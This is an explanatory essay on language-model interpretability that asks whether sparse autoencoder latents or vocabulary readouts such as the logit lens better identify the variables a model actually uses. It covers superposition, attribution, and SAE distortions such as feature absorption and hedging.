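# Sparse autoencoder latents and vocabulary readouts: does sparsity find the variables a language model uses?

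## Background: latents, readouts and what it means for a variable to matter

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such a model can complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The natural way to reach that answer takes two steps: the animal that spins webs is a spider, and a spider has eight legs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model that does this must represent it as a pattern of numbers inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the prompt on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". An intermediate result like this, which the model computes and then uses in later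 computation, is a working variable.

Such a variable is hard to find without knowing beforehand what to look for. The numbers that encode "spider" also encode the grammar of the sentence, the prediction that a number comes next, and much else. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, have two general-purpose ways of analyzing this mixture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits it into a large set of learned components, only a few of which are active at once. A vocabulary readout describes it by scoring the words in the model's own vocabulary. In his July 2026 contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, treated the choice between them as a question of importance. He wrote that SAEs "just target sparsity",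 so their components need further filtering, and that how easily a model can put something into words probably tracks importance better.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, which initially encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Attention layers move information between positions, and the layers between them (MLPs) work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

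*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. If one layer works out that the animal is a spider and a later layer uses this to retrieve the number of legs, then "spider" has to be represented in the residual stream between those layers, which considerably narrows where to look for it.

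The activation vector has hundreds of entries in a small language model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single entry has a special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour from the model. So researchers look for directions instead of entries. They usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the vector is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A feature is a direction that the model itself uses for some property, so calling a direction a feature is a hypothesis about the model and can be wrong.

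Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1. If the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so measuring along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on a large sample of the first one's activations. Its task is to take in an activation and rebuild it from a dictionary of directions. In the baseline version that Gao and colleagues set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an activation $x$ with $d$ entries passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

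$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

The $n$ numbers $z_i$, which together form the vector $z$, are the latents. The encoder measures how far the activation points along a latent's encoder direction $e_i$, adds an offset $c_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function), so a latent is either off or positive. Each latent also owns a decoder direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector $b$ plus the sum of all the $z_i d_i$. Training adjusts the directions, the offsets and $b$ to minimise

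$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets by hand. This second term keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Without it, an SAE with enough latents could copy its input exactly and learn nothing about the input's structure. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

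The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents on each token. This gives the researcher direct control over L0, the average number of latents active per token. Gao and colleagues, for example, ran one comparison on dictionaries of 32,768 latents and another at an L0 of 128.

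Latents have no labels after training. As Peng and colleagues explain, researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and prompting a language model to describe what they have in common. Labels from this procedure include "Rabbit", "Byzantine Empire", "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" and "Something that ends in 'it'". To find the hidden animal in the web-spinning prompt, one would list the latents active there and look for one whose top texts are about spiders. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which obscures the fact that a latent is a unit of the SAE and may not match anything the language model uses.

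### The logit lens

A vocabulary readout can do without a second network, because the language model already owns a matrix that turns vectors into words. The simplest one, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an activation $h_\ell$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The vocabulary readout at the last layer is the model's actual prediction, and at an earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Each row of $W_U$ is in effect a direction already labeled with a token.

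*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15 upwards, the lens first gave fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". It gave "legs" and the unnamed animal, "spider", only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the output, but earlier layers may hold a concept along a different direction, and then the unembedding returns gibberish. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, corrects for this with an average linear map from each layer to the last.

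### Measuring importance

An SAE latent about spiders or a high score for the token "spider" suggests that the model may be using a variable for spiders. Confirming this requires changing the model's activations along the corresponding direction and measuring how the output changes. The importance of a direction is the size of that effect on a stated output.

A direction's importance depends on the stated output. Suppose the output is the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6". If a direction that represents "a number comes next" raises both logits equally, it has no importance for the difference, even though the model might not produce a digit without it.

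Ablation removes a direction's contribution to the activation and lets the remaining layers run. For a latent, one subtracts $z_i d_i$; for a direction $v$ of length one, one subtracts the activation's component along it, $(v \cdot h)\,v$. If the output gets worse, that suggests the model was relying on the direction. But ablation may change little even when the model uses the direction, because a second direction may carry the same information. A crude edit can also damage the output when the model was not relying on the direction, by pushing the activation somewhere it never goes in normal use.

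Patching replaces the value along the direction with the value from another run, such as one on a prompt whose hidden animal is the ant. If $h'$ is the activation in that other run, the patched activation is $h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$. The swap of "spider" and "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a variant that exchanged the amounts along two directions within a single prompt. Many ways of damaging an activation will make "8" less likely, but few will make the model give the specific answer predicted for an ant, "6", so a successful patch is better evidence than a successful ablation.

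Both methods need a fresh run of the model for every direction under test, which adds up when each token has a hundred or more active latents. Attribution is the cheap estimate. Write $y$ for the stated output and $\nabla_x y$ for its gradient, the rate at which $y$ changes as each entry of the activation changes. Removing latent $i$ moves the activation by $-z_i d_i$, so to first order

$$y(x) - y(x - z_i d_i) \;\approx\; z_i \,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y)$$

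The right-hand side is the latent's attribution, which is its activation times the gradient of the output along its decoder direction. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient needed to compute every latent's attribution.

The estimate is accurate only where the straight-line approximation is. If a later layer responds to the amount $s$ of "spider" as $\min(s, 1)$, and $s$ is 3, then a slightly smaller $s$ would change nothing, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. Yet removing "spider" completely would reduce the response from 1 to 0. Attribution overstates the effect when the response is steep only near the current value. When researchers rank latents by attribution, it is therefore worth using ablation or patching to confirm the top-ranked ones.

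### Rare, large, decodable, used

Four properties of a direction tend to run together in discussions of what a model represents, and only the last of them is importance.

Rarity is about how often a latent is active across a body of text, and it implies little about whether the model uses that latent. A direction for "this text is in English" would be active on most tokens of most training sets, and the next word depends on the language. But a latent active on one token in a million may point along a direction that no later layer uses.

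Variance is the share of the activation's variation that lies along a direction, and squared reconstruction error measures how much of that variation an SAE fails to capture. Because the residual stream is additive, variance can be a poor guide to which components matter. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream until some layer actively deletes it. Once the model has used "spider" to retrieve "8", the "spider" component can remain large and easy to find in later layers that no longer use it. Small components can also matter a lot if later weights amplify them. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of the activation that the Jacobian lens picks out never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, although multi-step reasoning depends on it heavily.

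A property is decodable if someone can recover it from the activation. The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations labeled with the property, such as whether the text is in Spanish. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, or uses it along the direction the probe found.

Gurnee and colleagues separated the two in an experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages that never named their own language, along with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" in all four cases. They then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model named the language as French, and its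 answer for the famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

The model used the fact that the text was Spanish when it continued in Spanish, but it got that information from somewhere other than the direction the researchers had changed. A claim about causal use therefore has to specify a particular direction and a particular output. The question "does the model use the language of the passage?" is too vague for any of these methods to answer.

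### One prompt, one task, or many contexts

How much a variable matters also depends on the range of text over which we measure its effect. On the web-spinning prompt, "spider" may determine the answer. Over a set of questions about the legs of various animals, it matters only when the animal is a spider, and a direction for "the question asks for a number of legs" may matter much more. Over ordinary text, "spider" hardly matters, because spiders seldom come up.

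Attribution as defined above applies to a single prompt, because the gradient depends on everything else in the activation. Research on circuits usually concerns a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour. The Jacobian lens has the broadest scope of the three. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the gradients from one prompt mix the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt, so they average over a thousand prompts to isolate the disposition.

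This kind of average measures what a small push along a direction would do, whether or not the direction is active in the contexts averaged over, so "spider" can score well even though it is rare. But if a push raises an output in half the contexts and lowers it in the other half, the effects cancel, and the direction appears not to matter even though it affects the output in every context.

Nanda's notion of importance is closer to the wide view, because he means concepts that many downstream tasks can use. Explaining why a model gave one strange answer requires the narrow view. A latent can rank near the top on one of these measures and near the bottom on another even when both measurements are correct.

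## The case for sparsity as a guide to a model's variables

If a language model stores more variables than it has dimensions, and can do so only because few are active at once, then an SAE's search for sparse directions should find those variables. The researcher would not need to know in advance what any of them is for.

### Superposition

In superposition, a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the nonnegative amounts of the two features, and let the activation be $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ returns $f_1$ whenever the second feature is off, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ returns $f_2$ whenever the first is off. The scheme fails only when both features are on. If their amounts are equal, for example, they cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither feature is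 present. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are on for only 0.25% of inputs.

Good recovery in this example depends on both the ReLU and the rarity of the features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

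Whether training finds such arrangements is an empirical matter, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, took up at Anthropic. They trained small networks to squeeze $N$ artificial features through $d$ dimensions and rebuild them on the other side:

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, w_i, \qquad \hat{f} = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by a weight. The paper calls this weight the feature's "importance", but the researchers chose it beforehand, so it is not a measure of causal importance.

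One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature weighted 30% less than the one before. A network without the ReLU kept the five features with the highest weights and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The network with the ReLU did the same when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, beginning with the low-weight ones.

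In another experiment, five equally weighted features, each active 5% of the time, shared two dimensions, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), so each feature leaks a little into the readouts of its two neighbours. The network learned a slight negative bias that suppresses this leak. The overlap with the other two features is negative, so the ReLU removes it without help from the bias.

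The networks could also compute on features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons between features and represented more than 40 of them.

Language contains many sparse features for a model to store. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. They also concede that it is very unclear how much of their toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

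### Getting the directions back

Suppose a researcher already knows the directions $w_i$ and wants the amounts $f_i$ behind a given activation. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many answers fit. Basis pursuit, a standard method from the field of compressed sensing, picks the answer with the smallest total size:

$$\min_f \lVert f \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wf = h$$

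It recovers the true amounts exactly if at most $k$ of the features are active at once and $W$ satisfies a restricted isometry property, meaning it roughly preserves the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. This property prevents two different sparse combinations from producing the same activation. Suitable random directions satisfy it once the number of dimensions reaches some constant times $k \log(N/k)$.

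With a million features and 100 active at a time, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 920, so a few thousand dimensions could plausibly be enough to recover the active features, depending on the constant. A single linear map that recovers every such combination would need a width that grows roughly with $k^2$, which is already 10,000 here before constants and logarithmic factors. Sparsity therefore allows a nonlinear decoder to recover far more features from the same number of dimensions than a linear readout can.

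Well-separated directions do not guarantee that features can be recovered from an activation. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. They are as far apart as possible, but they sum to zero. An input with all three features equally active therefore gives the same activation as an input with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

With a language model, the researcher does not know the directions either. Finding them from a sample of activations is called dictionary learning, and SAEs are one method for doing it. The penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ in the SAE loss plays the same role as the quantity basis pursuit minimises. The guarantees are weaker here because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. According to Shi and colleagues, one SAE variant provably recovers the true directions when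 the activations come from a particular statistical model. According to another analysis, which solved for the best SAE in closed form, that SAE recovers the true features only under stringent conditions on sparsity.

Checking whether a real model meets such conditions is hard because it requires knowing the true directions. Some of the conditions probably fail at least in part. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which a language model represents a quantity along a curve, or a concept across several dimensions. A dictionary of single directions cannot capture either with one latent.

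*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because of scale and partly out of concern that an iterative solver might extract features the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so an MLP layer could probably extract whatever the encoder can. This is the argument's most direct link between sparse directions and the model's own variables. It supports the claim that the model could use what an SAE finds, but does not establish that the model actually uses it.

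### A short description

Another argument for sparsity comes from information theory. Suppose we send an activation to someone who already has the dictionary. Sending all 4,096 entries at 8 bits each takes 32,768 bits. With a dictionary of 65,536 latents, each active latent takes 16 bits to name and 8 more for its value, so 100 active latents take 2,400 bits, plus the bits needed to correct the reconstruction error. Arbitrary numbers do not compress, so if a code this short still rebuilds the activation well, it presumably captures real structure in the data.

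*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) develops this view and treats sparsity as a special case of minimising description length. It also requires the parts of the description to be independent and additive, so that a person can interpret each latent without looking at the others. It finds that the sparsest description is sometimes not the shortest, and that minimising length directly then gives more intuitive results. The paper's demonstration used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images.

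The sparsest dictionary does not always give the shortest total description, which counts both the dictionary and the messages written with it. Suppose every text in a sample mentions one of four colours and one of four shapes. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape has 8 latents, two of them active on each text, and it takes 2 bits to name the colour and 2 to name the shape. A dictionary with a latent for each combination, such as "red triangle", has 16 latents, one active on each text, and naming it takes 4 bits. The second dictionary is twice as sparse, but it is also twice as large and its messages are no shorter. Someone minimising total length would therefore choose the first, which also seems the more natural set of variables.

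Description length has a mixed record as a practical guide. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure of the total information in the autoencoder and the data, hoping that the best dictionary would minimise it. The measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than sparser ones because they rebuilt the activations more accurately. The team went back to judging dictionaries by a mixture of manual inspection, reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and tests on toy models.

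Even a perfect measure of description length would apply only to the activations, so it would reward capturing anything in them, whether or not later layers use it.

### The first dictionaries

The main experiment in *Towards Monosemanticity* used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion MLP activations from it and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

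One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No neuron comes close to matching this latent, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point. An SAE on that model produced a similar latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

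Latents' effects on the model's output are stronger evidence. They provide an independent check because SAE training uses only the activations, not what the rest of the model does with them. Ablating the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and fixing latents at high values made it generate text that fitted the latents' interpretations.

To test whether the typical latent was as clean as the hand-picked ones, one author scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The sample covered 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. It included lower activations because many neurons that look clean at their highest activations turn out to be mixtures lower down. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median range for latents scored 12, where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. However,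 dictionaries that barely change from their random initialization have since also done well on several standard evaluations, so good interpretability scores are easier to get than this result suggests.

Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. The structure in the original dictionary therefore came at least partly from what the model had learned, rather than from the statistics of the text alone.

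However, a one-layer model is an easy test of whether sparsity finds the variables a model uses. The MLP's output goes straight to the final normalisation and unembedding, so nearly any direction in it will change some logits, and there is no later layer to use an intermediate result such as "spider". The experiment shows that a sparse dictionary can find directions with sensible effects on the output, but it cannot show that the dictionary finds variables the model uses in later steps of its computation.

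Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported that their latents were easier to interpret under automated labeling than the units of comparable methods. They also reported that the latents let them identify more precisely which components are responsible for a given behaviour.

*Towards Monosemanticity* also reports that sparsity was not enough to give each neuron a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues first tried building sparsity into the language model itself, and in some models allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain this with an example in which a neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context only,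 the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training to predict text therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts. They argue that SAEs avoid the problem because they are trained to minimise squared error. If they are right, clean latents depend on the choice of reconstruction loss as well as on sparsity.

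### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

The best evidence that sparse dictionaries find the variables a model uses comes from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave it a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Reaching that answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, and the prompt never mentions Texas.

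They found a group of units for "Texas" active in between. When they suppressed these units and activated the corresponding ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the same kind of evidence.

The units belong to a cross-layer transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE and also describes activity with a large dictionary of rarely active units. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. In the cross-layer version, each unit can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. A unit therefore has to help predict what the model computes next, which ties it more closely to the computation than reconstructing an activation does.

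Two further cases from the same work involve variables that would have been hard to guess. In Peng and colleagues' account, the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "starving rabbit". Units for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active by the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second, and further interventions supported this. In the other case, the model added 36 and 59. Units for a sum ending in 5 and for the addition of a number near 40 to a number near 50 combined to give 95.

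Sparsity only partly explains these results. Lindsey and colleagues drew their diagrams, which they call attribution graphs, after pruning the units with little influence on the output. "Texas" was one candidate among the transcoder's many active units, and a causal score helped pick it out.

Each attribution graph is also limited to a single prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these graphs as explaining a model's behavior on a specific example, and contrasts this with explaining the model as a whole. Superposition is again the obstacle to explaining the whole model. Because directions overlap, two units can appear to be connected through the model's weights when the connection is a side effect of the overlap. Researchers worked on one prompt at a time mainly to avoid this problem.

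### Concepts nobody thought to look for

By 2025, SAEs had lost to simpler methods in large benchmarks on detecting and steering concepts. Peng and colleagues accept those results but argue that the benchmarks test the wrong task. In the benchmarks, the researcher names a concept in advance, such as whether a text mentions a basketball player, and the method has to detect or steer it. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are suited to problems where the concept is unknown and has to be found, such as working out what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

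They have a plausible explanation for the difference. An SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the original activation, so a classifier trained on the original has an advantage. But that classifier needs labels for a concept someone has already thought of. An SAE can produce a list of candidates without using labels, and the list is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. If the "rabbit" unit had responded to all animals, it would have done little to show whether the model had planned its rhyme.

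Mistakes also matter less in discovery. A latent that misses half the relevant texts makes a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis that the researcher can test by other means.

Their other main example comes from Movva and colleagues (2025), who studied which properties of news headlines predict reader engagement. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful.

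The headline result is good evidence that SAEs find informative properties of text. It has little bearing on which variables a language model uses, because engagement measures how readers respond, and the model that produced the embeddings may never use the property that predicts it. Of the two main examples, only the work of Lindsey and colleagues is about a model's own computation. Both examples also used a second criterion to select the useful units from the dictionary. For the headlines it was predicting engagement, and for the attribution graphs it was influence on the output.

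The argument favors SAEs over classifiers more strongly than over vocabulary readouts, because a vocabulary readout also lists concepts that nobody specified beforehand. SAEs have an advantage for concepts that have no word of their own, such as "a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50".

Discovery matters particularly for safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and use the list to catch unanticipated dangers. Peng and colleagues' argument requires much less, because an incomplete dictionary can still reveal unexpected features, even though it can't show that the model has no others.

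### Stored directions and used directions

The argument so far assumes that later computation uses the directions in which activations are sparse. There is some reason to expect this. Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other, and the toy networks dropped features whose weight in the loss was too low to justify the interference. A language model under similar pressure should keep few directions that don't improve its predictions.

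However, the toy networks had to output every feature they were given, so every feature they stored was useful for their task. Language models don't have this requirement, and a network can have readable directions that it didn't learn. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a suitable random, untrained MLP layer makes every pairwise combination of its on-off inputs approximately readable. In a trained model, a direction for "French and about cooking" might exist for the same reason, even if no later layer uses it.

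The assumption can also fail when the model uses a variable that the SAE does not separate out. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) call the SAE objective only a substitute for the goal of finding meaningful features. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer depends on several attributes, including the two names and their order. When two of these attributes were present in the same activations, SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight and the model needed both.

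## What the sparsity objective rewards, and why importance is not part of it

Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs favour larger attributes. This follows from the loss that SAEs minimise. In a simplified case, we can calculate exactly how much a latent for a given feature lowers that loss, and the calculation does not involve the feature's effect on the model's output.

### How much one latent lowers the loss

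Suppose the features have directions of length one, all at right angles, so that the SAE can handle each of them separately. On a token where a feature has size $a$, a latent with the same direction and activation $z$ leaves a loss of

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The best activation is therefore slightly smaller than the true size, and the loss that remains is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent, the SAE misses the feature entirely and the loss is $a^2$. The difference is $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. If the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, the latent lowers the average loss by

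$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

This reduction in the training loss depends on how often the feature occurs, how large it is, and the penalty coefficient. After collecting the activations, researchers could delete every later layer of the language model and training would produce the same dictionary.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and there are two features. One tracks something like the formatting of the text and barely affects the stated output. The other, "spider", is rare and smaller but affects it strongly.

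| | Bookkeeping | "Spider" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, $p$ | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Size when present, $a$ | 3 | 1 |
| Effect on the output per unit, $g$ | 0.01 | 4 |
| Loss saved, $p(a - 0.1)^2$ | 0.4205 | 0.000081 |
| Saving with error weighted by effect, $p a^2 g^2$ | 0.000045 | 0.0016 |

The bookkeeping latent lowers the objective about 5,200 times as much as the "spider" latent does, so an SAE with room for only one of them would learn the bookkeeping latent. The last row omits the penalty and replaces the squared error with the squared change that the error causes in the output. By that measure, the "spider" latent gives about 36 times as large a reduction as the bookkeeping latent.

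A sparsity objective favours common features. The penalty limits how many latents are active on a token, but giving a latent to a feature larger than the threshold of $\lambda/2$ reduces the total loss more the more often that feature appears. Size also determines which latents are active in TopK SAEs, which keep the $K$ largest latents instead of using a penalty. Even if "spider" has its own latent, that latent stays off on any token where $K$ other features are larger than its size of 1.

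If the dictionary is wide enough for both features, the SAE learns both. On a token where both are present, the bookkeeping feature has an activation of 2.9 and the "spider" feature has an activation of 0.9. The researcher can't tell from these activations that removing "spider" would change the output by 4 and removing bookkeeping would change it by 0.03.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how strongly a feature's frequency affects whether an SAE finds it. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The features had similar sizes, but the most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Four SAE designs, each with the right number of latents and the right L0, reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%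 of the true directions, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent features.

This test is harsh because the quantity $k \log(N/k)$ from compressed sensing is about 101 here, so 100 dimensions are at best barely enough. But in a version where all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so finding them was possible. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of samples instead of to each one, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions in that version, so unequal frequency is evidently not the only obstacle.

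Some researchers try to fix this by weighting the error by effect when they train dictionaries. This changes which directions the SAE finds, and giving priority to important directions can make it better or worse at separating the features from each other. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies the last step of a network, where a matrix turns activations into output scores. If the matrix multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the second. On artificial data whose factors were sparse before this scaling, an SAE trained with the scaling removed matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.84, against 0.50 with the scaling left in. When the factors were sparse after the scaling, the average was 0.48 with the scaling removed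 and 0.84 with it left in.

### Splitting and absorption

The calculation so far assumed that the SAE gives each feature its own latent with the correct direction. But real features are correlated and some imply others, so the same objective can favour the wrong directions.

Suppose that words starting with L share a component of size 1, and that capitalized and lower-case words each add a component of size 0.3 in a separate direction. A single latent for the shared component leaves a squared error of 0.09 on every such word. Two latents, one for each case, can remove that error with still only one latent firing per word. An SAE with spare latents will therefore tend to split "starts with L" in two.

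Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair in one of the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One latent responded to lower-case "l" at the start of a word and the other to capital "L". The researchers consider this kind of feature splitting fairly harmless because both latents are easy to recognise. However, it complicates any ranking by importance. If the model uses a single variable for the first letter, that variable's effect is divided between the two latents, so each looks less important over a whole task than the variable is.

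Absorption is a worse distortion. Because "short" starts with S, the "starts with S" feature is present whenever the "short" feature is. If both features have size 1, two separate latents have a combined activation of 2, which gives a penalty of 0.40 at $\lambda = 0.2$. One latent pointing halfway between the two directions produces the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of 0.28. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that also contains "starts with S", and a "starts with S" latent that stays off on that word.

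The paper reproduces this in a toy model with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When a specific feature appeared only alongside a general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing in exactly the cases where both were present, and the latent for the specific feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

Gemma 2 2B was asked for the first letter of various words, and the output was measured as the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is the best score). On "short", however, it was inactive, and a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The direction of this second latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a probe for the letter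 S, but the latent was about five times as active as the usual S latent, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the logit difference far more than ablating any other latent. Once the probe's direction was removed from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

The result of a causal test is therefore correct but misleading here. The test ranks a latent labeled "short" as the most important for spelling and gives the latent labeled "starts with S" an importance of zero, even though the model was using the first letter. Filtering latents by effect cannot fix this, because no latent in the dictionary has the right direction and also fires on all the right words.

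Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose as dictionaries became wider or sparser. Their measure probably understates the rate, since it counts a case only if the usual latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

### Hedging and the choice of L0

A narrower dictionary has less absorption, but its latents mix correlated features. Suppose one feature is present on 25% of samples, and a second appears on a fifth of those samples and nowhere else. Both have size 1, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second on 5% of all samples, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it towards the second feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the first appears alone and better when both appear. If we ignore the bias and the penalty,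 the best direction has a component along the second feature about a quarter as large as its component along the first, which reduces the error to 0.038.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE on this example and found the same mixture of about one quarter. They call this hedging. A larger sparsity penalty does not prevent it, because adding the second feature doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of the one it should exclude.

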